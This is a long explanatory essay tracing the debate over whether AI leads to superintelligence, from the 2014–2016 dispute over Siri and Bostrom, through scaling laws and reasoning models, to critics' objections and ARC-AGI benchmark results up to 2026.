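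The scientists cited Siri as evidence that money and theory were accumulating in AI research. They did not claim that Siri might take over or that a larger Siri would be dangerous, though TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* gave readers almost the opposite impression. Their separate case for superintelligence was that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that machines might then improve their own design, as Good had argued. This supports the claim that superintelligence is possible but does not show when it might arrive.

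They argued for preparing early by imagining that an advanced alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would reach Earth in a few decades. Humanity, they suggested, would hardly just wait for it to arrive. They complained that there was little serious research on the risks outside four non-profit institutes.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, thought this was a distraction. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), he contrasted "true AI", such as the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001*, with "Siri in your iPhone or Roomba [a robot vacuum cleaner] in your kitchen". He called true AI "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible", because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. He also rejected the opposite camp, whose view that computers could never think left nothing to discuss. He thought it mattered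 more that machines without any understanding were taking over more and more tasks, and that people might misuse them.

Floridi's comparison with a dishwasher explains how he could hold both views. A dishwasher cleans plates without thinking about them better than a person does. A phone can likewise beat a chess master or find the fastest route by processing large amounts of data. It would be a mistake to infer from such successes that a mind will follow, and Floridi doubted that anyone could explain how superintelligence would develop from a car's ability to park itself.

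He also warned against extending a growth curve forever, because growth that looks exponential can level off. The Economist had joked that American turkeys, which had more than doubled in weight since 1929, would be as big as people in 150 years. A hostile reply in The Next Web (2016) correctly objected that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen. But it appealed to the "unrelenting logic" of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, without explaining why that trend should continue or why more transistors would produce a mind.

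Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's imitation game, before 16 July 2018. None did, so his short-term forecast was good. His stronger conclusion, that any concern about superintelligence was "laughable", needed more support. Not knowing how to build something is a reason to doubt that it will arrive soon, but it is only weak evidence about the next fifty years. His later essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, presented Microsoft's Tay as "the state of AI today". Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to post racist abuse. Its failure was evidence of what AI products could do in 2016, but hardly any evidence of what they could do by 2040.

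In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a founder of the company that makes the Roomba, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". A neural network could find the cats in a set of videos, but it did not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba could clean a floor and avoid the stairs, but it treated a person as another obstacle and did not know that houses exist. Brooks thought a dangerous machine would need to understand the world and human motives and have goals of its own, and that more computing power would not provide any of these. He pointed out that winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and he credited that success mainly to better mathematics.

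Brooks then cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than amateurs. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", and called the time scale "a completely open question". This undermined his own date, because if the question is open, he had no basis for ruling out the next hundred years. Brooks later popularised the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, which Econlib (2018) quotes in an interview with Brooks. The first half of the saying supports his impatience with the alarm of 2014, but the second half is a reason to be careful about promising centuries of safety.

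Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the dispute its most quoted line when he told Splinter in 2015, for *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. This was good evidence that people and programs learn differently, but it didn't show that a machine has to learn as efficiently as a person to reach the same level.

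Ng was more specific in an answer HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. He said that almost all the economic value of neural networks at the time came from supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and that labelled data was limited. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but said nobody could predict when it would come. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Large language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text, became prominent within a few years.

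### Bostrom's position and the case for starting early

Much of this criticism addressed a claim Bostrom had not made. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes his forecast that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and a smaller but real chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He thought superintelligence might follow fairly soon after that, and that the result might be extremely good or as bad as human extinction.

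Bostrom and his supporters argued that even if highly intelligent machines were decades away or more, keeping them safe was so hard that research should start immediately. This argument did not depend on Siri being nearly intelligent. Brundage complained that newspaper articles kept "debunking" Bostrom and his supporters by listing what current AI could not do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning to control a superintelligence would take thirty years and that its makers would see it coming only five years ahead. If they waited for that warning before starting, they would finish twenty-five years too late. Anyone who accepts those numbers has enough reason to start now if there is a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within forty years, even though it probably won't arrive by then.

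The famous analogies to an alien arrival and to overpopulation on Mars both make assumptions about timing. In the first, the aliens have announced that they will arrive in a few decades, but nobody has received such a message about AI. In the second, Mars has no inhabitants yet, and if it ever fills up, the colonists will see the crowding many years ahead. Bostrom, however, worried that AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for people to respond.

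Ng's better objection was practical. He said the danger was so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to committees studying it, as long as he didn't have to join one. This is a real disagreement with Bostrom, because starting early only helps if people can do useful work before they know how the machines will operate. Some of that work probably can't begin so early, since research on a particular design has to wait for the design. But researchers could already study general problems, such as a machine that carries out an instruction literally and harms the person who gave it. Brundage thought Bostrom had shown why several obvious safeguards would fail, though none of Bostrom's better proposals was ready to use.

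Brundage also collected objections that did address Bostrom's argument. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because he saw intelligence as a collection of many separate abilities with no single place to improve. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that growing complexity might stop machines from improving, which could also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. If either is right, human-level AI might not lead quickly to superintelligence, a question that a list of Siri's mistakes could not have settled.

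### What Amazon and Apple replaced

In Apple's 2019 patent filing *Knowledge-based Framework For Improving Natural Language Understanding*, the assistant still matches the words of a request to the properties of a subject, much as Siri's founders had planned more than a decade earlier.

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant built on large language models, in February 2025. Apple presented a more capable Siri in June 2024 but postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly said that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini.

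The main change is in the middle of the process, where the old software sorted each request into a known intent and filled in its slots. A language model can interpret a request that no developer wrote a sample for, and it can break the picnic example into steps: check the forecast, move the event, and write to the guests. Amazon and Apple got this ability by bringing in a different kind of system, not by adding skills to the old assistants.

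They kept the connections to other software. Apple's *Reminders*, a page for developers, explains how a reminder app can offer its actions to Siri. The developer adopts a standard description of each action, which specifies an intent, its parameters and its results. Parameters do the same job as slots, so the last stage of the process would look familiar to anyone who wrote an Alexa skill in 2017.

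Amazon had prepared for such a replacement. Kumar and colleagues expected language technology to change quickly, so they kept the developer interface independent of any particular model. An intent was like a function's name and its slots were like the function's inputs, so Amazon could swap the software that filled them in.

In this arrangement, a language model can still act only through the tools it has. If the reminders app cannot trigger an alert when a phone call begins, the model cannot set one, even if it interprets the request perfectly. It may find another way to help, such as offering a reminder at a time when the user usually makes calls.

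### Were the old assistants a step?

Whether voice assistants were a step toward superintelligence depends on what "a step toward" means. It could mean that superintelligence would be a larger version of the same thing, that it would reuse a part of voice assistants, that they contributed resources to developing it, or that they provided evidence of what is feasible.

Enlarging the first Siri was a very poor route to superintelligence. A bigger version would have had more intents, slots and connected services, each of which a person would have had to define. That process doesn't lead to a program that can handle a task nobody had anticipated, let alone one that outperforms the best scientists. Dreyfus's complaint about first steps applies well here, because the simple version of the problem left out what makes the full version hard.

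The parts of voice assistants have lasted better, and speech recognition is the clearest case. According to SRI, its DECIPHER project was instrumental in developing the speech recognition technology of its spin-off Nuance, which Siri later used. Modern assistants still have to recognise speech, though engineers have changed the methods. But speech recognition lets a person talk to a machine without making the machine any better at reasoning, so it would make a superintelligence easier to use more than it helps anyone build one. The same is true of links to calendars, lights and taxis, which give a capable system more ways to act.

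The assistants also produced training data. Amazon added transcripts of what people said to Alexa to the training material for its speech recogniser, along with the recogniser's own output, giving less weight to sentences with lower confidence scores. Millions of short commands, spoken in kitchens and in many accents, are excellent for training speech recognition but much less useful for training reasoning, because they contain few explanations, arguments or worked problems.

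Voice assistants' contribution to AI hardware and funding is harder to judge. Alexa and Siri ran on remote servers, and their popularity gave large companies a reason to buy more servers and hire machine learning specialists. But Loukides and Lorica attributed the surge of interest in AI to cheaper computing and storage in general, and to the photographs and conversations that people had put online. Assistants were one of many uses of those resources. The scientists in The Independent had called assistants symptoms of the investment, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused it.

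The assistants showed that speech recognition worked well enough for everyday use and that people would talk to a machine, both of which many experts in 1990 would have doubted. The assistants were little evidence about general intelligence, because their engineers had decided in advance what they could do. CALO was more informative, because its researchers were trying to build a system that could learn on the job and cope with surprises. More than 300 researchers worked on it for five years, and their work led to a popular assistant without those abilities. In 2011, this was a reason to think that general ability was still far off, or that it would need another method.

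## 2017 to 2024: language models and the case for scaling

A large language model is a single network that learns from a vast amount of text. Unlike the first Siri and Alexa, it can do tasks that nobody programmed, and users describe each task in words. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a network design based on attention that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Engineers soon found that larger transformers were better at predicting text, and that the improvement was regular enough to write as a formula. By 2020 some people were arguing that size alone might lead to general intelligence.

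### How one model learns many tasks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training program works through a huge collection of text and repeats four steps.

1. It gives the model a passage that stops at some point.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next.
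4. It adjusts the weights slightly, so that the model would give that token a higher probability another time.

To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

A language model needs different skills to predict different pieces of text well. It needs a fact to continue "The capital of Australia is", some French to continue a French phrasebook, and arithmetic to finish "48 plus 76 is". Programmers don't have to separate these tasks, because one measure of error covers them all.

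Until 2020, developers usually had to retrain a language model for each task, using thousands of examples or more. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put up to about 100 examples in GPT-3's prompt, the text a user gives the model, without changing its weights. In one test, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles when given only a description of the task and 67% when also given examples. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, so the model seems to have learned the task from the prompt. But it could almost never spell a word backwards, perhaps because it processes text in tokens, which usually cover several letters each.

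An Alexa developer would have had to write a separate skill with a program to strip out the symbols. That program would have got every word right, and GPT-3 got a third of them wrong, but GPT-3's users could set it a new task by typing a few examples.

A model that only continues text is awkward to use. If someone asks it to explain gravity to a child, it may continue with similar requests, since lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, addressed this in three stages. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, they used that network's scores as rewards and adjusted GPT-3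 to produce answers that scored higher. This last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The training also helped with requests that it barely covered, such as questions about computer code. The first stage used about 13,000 sample requests, far too little text to teach a model much about the world, so the training probably helped it use what it had already learned.

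OpenAI's o1 (2024) drew attention to a further stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such method. The model writes out its reasoning on a hard mathematics or programming problem before it answers. Fixed rules then score the result by comparing the answer with the correct one or running the code, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem, the training makes the reasoning in those two more likely and the reasoning in the other six less likely, and nobody has to write a worked solution.

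DeepSeek's researchers reported that behaviors such as self-checking appeared during this process. Longer reasoning also gives a model more computation per answer, because the network runs once for every token it writes. But the method depends on a reliable checker, which a program can provide for arithmetic but not for judging whether a business plan is wise.

### The scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a bigger model or on more text. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which is another name for weights. They fitted this formula to the results:

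L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, or average prediction error. For each token, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
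- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, and B and β play the same roles in it.

The original constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They noticed that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla. One of the original researchers confirmed that the team's fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which imply a ratio of about 20.

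The table applies them to Chinchilla, to a model with ten times the parameters and text, and to one with a hundred times as much of each. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying both N and D by ten requires a hundred times as much compute.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
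| Compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^27 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.0815 | 0.0366 | 0.0164 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.0752 | 0.0324 | 0.0139 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.974 | 1.886 | 1.848 |
| Typical probability of the right token (e^−L) | 13.9% | 15.2% | 15.8% |

The first tenfold step removes more than half of the reducible loss, but the typical probability of the right token rises by only 1.3 percentage points. The second step takes another hundredfold increase in compute and raises that probability by about half as much. These figures also extrapolate far beyond the models used in the fit. The standard error on E is 0.03, nearly as large as either of the other terms in the middle column.

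Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Earlier research had advised putting most of any extra compute into size, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. A later re-test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), supported the advice. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do so because the rule ignores the cost of running a model after training, and small models are cheaper to run.

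### What the formula doesn't predict

The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but not which abilities it will have. With the corrected constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. No one could have predicted from this small difference that Chinchilla would score 7 points higher on an exam.

GPT-3's arithmetic was even harder to predict. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model, and the loss fell smoothly as the models got larger. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, and it solved fewer than one in ten of the harder problems. The largest got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. It had not just memorised the answers, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. On trivia questions,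 by contrast, scores rose steadily with size.

Some of the jump may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose successive models get each digit of a four-digit answer right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. Their share of fully correct answers rises from 6% to 41% to 81%. This helps explain a sudden jump afterwards, but to predict one, a forecaster would still have had to know how accurate a model with a given loss would be on each digit.

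Average loss can also hide changes in important abilities. Most words in a mathematical proof are routine, and the argument's validity depends on a few of them. A model could get much better at predicting those few with little change in its average loss. Its loss could also fall because it got better at style and common phrases, without any improvement at proofs. Nobody knows what loss, if any, would correspond to the abilities of a good scientist, so the formula can't be used to predict when AGI or superintelligence will arrive without further assumptions.

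### The case that scale would be enough

Before GPT-3, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a historical argument for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson*. He described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Progress then stalled, and a more general method that used far more computation did better. That method was deep search in chess, search combined with learning from self-play in Go, and learning from large datasets in speech recognition and computer vision. Since computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton expected methods that can use more of it to keep winning.

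Sutton's examples are strong evidence against hand-written rules, and the replacement of Alexa's old software fits them well. They are weaker evidence for language models because his winning programs were all narrow, and getting better at one task doesn't show how to make a system general. Sutton also wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing arguably contains much of what people have discovered.

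In a 2020 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern set out the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. He suggested why size might produce real ability and not only better mimicry. Small networks with little data learn superficial patterns, but harder and more varied problems can force a network to learn the true rule. For example, a network could memorise all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there are a trillion sums of two numbers below a million, and learning to carry digits is far easier than memorising them all.

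GPT-3 was the best evidence for this view at the time. It was essentially GPT-2 with over 100 times as many parameters, yet it was much better at learning new tasks from a prompt. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. In a follow-up, Gwern wrote that the scaling curves "have not bent".

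*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023, reported early experiments with GPT-4. A sceptical paper from that June, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, cited it as a sign that some people felt GPT-4 was close to AGI. The sceptics accepted that GPT-4 was already superhuman in some respects and general in others, but they listed many things it could not do and suspected that each new GPT model brought a smaller gain than the last.

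The case for scaling is inductive. Loss had fallen predictably as compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss had kept gaining abilities that nobody had programmed, so more compute should produce the missing ones. This argument had much better support than the claims Dreyfus attacked, because researchers had measured the trend at many points and one model did many tasks. The weakest step is still the one from lower loss to new abilities, which rested on past experience rather than a law.

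### High scores and understanding

Critics replied that high scores could overstate what language models understood. Brown and colleagues also warned that human-level results on a benchmark could exaggerate a model's real ability. They had to treat their own scores with caution because a bug in their software had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text. They found that the leaked questions had little effect on most results, and they marked or withheld the doubtful ones.

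*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described a "heated debate" over whether these systems understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traced many of their failures to their training as next-word predictors. It also argued that decoding a simple cipher at all, even with mistakes, is remarkable for a system trained only to predict words.

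Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two experiments that suggest different answers to whether neural networks learn accurate internal models of the world. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, but found that its internal activity represented the board and that it used this representation to play. In a later study, a network learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet the map that researchers recovered from it was full of impossible streets. Only further probing can show whether a network that scores well has an accurate internal model or a badly broken one.

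Later evidence weakened the simplest versions of both positions. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls that he thought of language models as toys until about 2021. He had been fairly sure that training a model to predict the next token could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, and he admits he was wrong. But when OpenAI released the much more expensive GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he found it only slightly better than GPT-4 on almost every benchmark. The large gains of those months came from o1, its successor o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which used reinforcement learning on top of text prediction. Progress therefore did not come only from training bigger models on more text, though reinforcement learning was also a general method that could use a lot of compute, as Sutton would have expected.

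### Limits in data, chips and power

The scaling law also shows how quickly scaling uses up training data. The largest model in the table needs 140 trillion tokens, about 340 times the filtered web text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3. That figure is uncertain, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that the best ratio for very large training runs could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, that range corresponds to about 60 to 200 trillion tokens.

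Developers can stretch the supply of training text in a few ways. They can filter web pages less strictly. OpenAI kept only 570 gigabytes from 45 terabytes of compressed pages, but the text it discarded would be worse. They can also repeat good text, as OpenAI did when it trained on Wikipedia more than three times over. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs little new human writing because the model produces its own attempts, but somebody has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers.

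Chips and electricity become a problem just as fast. Suppose, in round numbers, that one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and uses a kilowatt, including cooling. Training Chinchilla would then require 170 chips running for 100 days. The model ten times larger would need 17,000 chips and 17 megawatts for the same period. The model a hundred times larger would need 1.7 million chips and 1.7 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor generates. Better chips, more efficient training methods or a longer run would reduce these figures, but canceling one tenfold increase in size and data would take a hundredfold improvement.

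Recent assessments differ on when such limits will matter. In March 2025, Carlini said that training data, compute and funding might run out, but he did not say when. He thought AGI could arrive within three years, or progress could plateau for five. Transformer's 2026 article reports that most leading researchers expected more data and compute to keep improving models in the immediate future. It quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as giving roughly even odds that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas".

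Money may run short before any physical resource does. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions in 2024. He compares this growth to the American space programme, whose share of federal spending rose about fortyfold in seven years and then halved in the next five. Unlike the moon landings, language models bring in revenue, so investors may keep funding larger models as long as each one earns enough to justify the next.

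## 2022 to 2026: objections to language models and the test results since

Most critics of language models accept that scaling improves them but deny that it leads to general intelligence, usually because they think the design lacks something that more text and more chips cannot supply. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it is reliable generalisation, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasise that a model stops learning when its training ends. Each objection implies that language models will keep failing at certain tasks, so test results can support or weaken it.

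### What "scaling alone" means

LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Barfield reported in *Startups and academics clash* (2025). The word "just" limits his claim to training a larger text predictor on more text until it becomes an AGI. The leading models of 2026 also have additions such as reinforcement learning, long written reasoning, a way to run code and a memory of earlier work. LeCun could therefore be right about scaling alone even if a system built around a language model reached AGI.

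*Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) describes an old objection that language models think in a single pass and cannot reason in long chains. That was a fair description of a plain text predictor, but the limit stopped mattering much once developers trained models to write out their reasoning.

Both sides can exploit this. A supporter can credit scaling with anything achieved by a system that contains a language model, and a critic can treat every addition as an admission that scaling failed. To avoid this, people would have to agree beforehand which additions count.

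The best-known survey on the question did not settle it, but 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

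The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the result as researchers' opinion of language models, but the survey question covered every current approach. Its wording also leaves unclear whether using a new kind of training counts as scaling up an old approach. OpenAI had released o1, which depended on such training, only months before the report came out. The 76% may also not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

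The respondents were much more sceptical than the heads of AI companies. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told AFP that the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested, less cynically, that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies. If he is right, both groups are biased samples, and the survey mainly shows that many informed people doubted scaling in early 2025.

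### Do errors accumulate?

One of LeCun's arguments is that a language model's mistakes accumulate because it builds on what it has already written. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake that spoils the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. When e is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. By this argument, long answers should almost always be wrong, however good the model is at short ones.

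But as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out, answers of several pages usually hold together, and models routinely correct themselves halfway through. The formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that no mistake is ever repaired. The paper replaces the first assumption by separating a small number k of key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

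Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all other tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1,000-token answer has ten key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and that each of the other 990 has a 0.001% chance. The whole answer then has about a 90% chance of being correct.

Under the revised formula, the chance of a correct answer still falls as answers get longer, but much more slowly, and the mechanism LeCun described does occur in some tasks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models how one mistake makes later ones more likely, because the language model builds on faulty text. According to Transformer, the best models carry out many long tasks without supervision but often aren't reliable at work with many steps. Errors therefore accumulate at a rate that depends on the model and the task, and LeCun's argument doesn't establish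 a fixed limit on answer length.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun's deeper objection is that text is a poor way to learn about the world. InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models* gives his example of an 18-month-old child, who understands gravity and cause and effect, and knows that hidden objects still exist, long before mastering language. He thinks language models lack this understanding because they learn from descriptions. AAAI's panel on embodied AI similarly argues that writers leave out the mundane knowledge they assume every reader has.

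In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however large the model became. He believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots could explain it correctly. Either the fact was in the training text, or the models inferred it from other things people had written. His claim that text cannot teach physical common sense was therefore too strong.

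A weaker claim has not been refuted, because answering a question about a table is much easier than catching a plate as it slides off. In March 2026 LeCun accepted that language models were becoming really good at generating code, but said this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In July he still called them a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Better tests of his view would require a system to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, or to control a machine in a real environment.

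### Reliable generalisation

Marcus has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length, but a network may learn a method that works only for the lengths it has seen. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he predicted that scale would not fix this and called for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

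In 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. The models solved small versions but failed beyond some number of discs, although the same simple procedure works for every size. Marcus took this as strong support for his objections to language models.

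*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes another explanation, that models make mistakes on such tasks because they cannot direct their attention precisely among many similar tokens. A formula based on this idea matched the observed error rates in several cases, including some where the researchers had given the model the procedure. If this explanation is right, a model may have the right rule and still lose its place, as a person might on move 700. That would still be a weakness, but language models can write a short program that would fix it.

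Marcus counts this use of programs as a success for the hybrids he recommended. He has a point, since a program is the kind of explicit rule he thought was missing. Similarly, 62% of the researchers who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

His 2022 title has held up less well. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, maintains a set of research-level mathematics problems called FrontierMath. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, and Epoch declared it saturated, meaning the best models now score too high on it to be told apart. Mathematics suits current training unusually well because a program can check the answers, but such results are still difficult to describe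 as imitation of familiar examples.

### Chollet's puzzles

In a 2019 paper, Chollet argued that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can train a system to do well on it with enough data. He argued that intelligence should instead be judged by how efficiently a system learns new tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

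Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that any shape touching a blue square turns blue, which most people would spot from three examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles helps a model little. If Chollet was right, a model trained on most of the web could still fail at puzzles that ordinary people find easy.

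Language models scored poorly on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark for five years after its release in 2019. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it could use far more computation per puzzle. Because o3 had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, its result was a success for language models with added training methods, and little evidence that scaling alone would have been enough.

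ARC-AGI-2 used the same format with harder rules. The best score was 3.0% in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition, which strictly limited computing costs, reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. By July 2026 the best score was 92.5%.

The third version replaced the puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major format change since 2019 and lists exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal among the new requirements. Players get no instructions and must experiment to learn what each control does and what counts as winning.

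According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize scores each level that an AI completes by dividing a typical human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that finished every level at that ratio would score 1% overall. The best score of 0.50% at the launch in March 2026 therefore showed that models were very bad at the games, but not that they could finish only one level in 200.

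| Model | Reported | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### The two harnesses

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. It also controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes.

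OpenAI objected to this before it released Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

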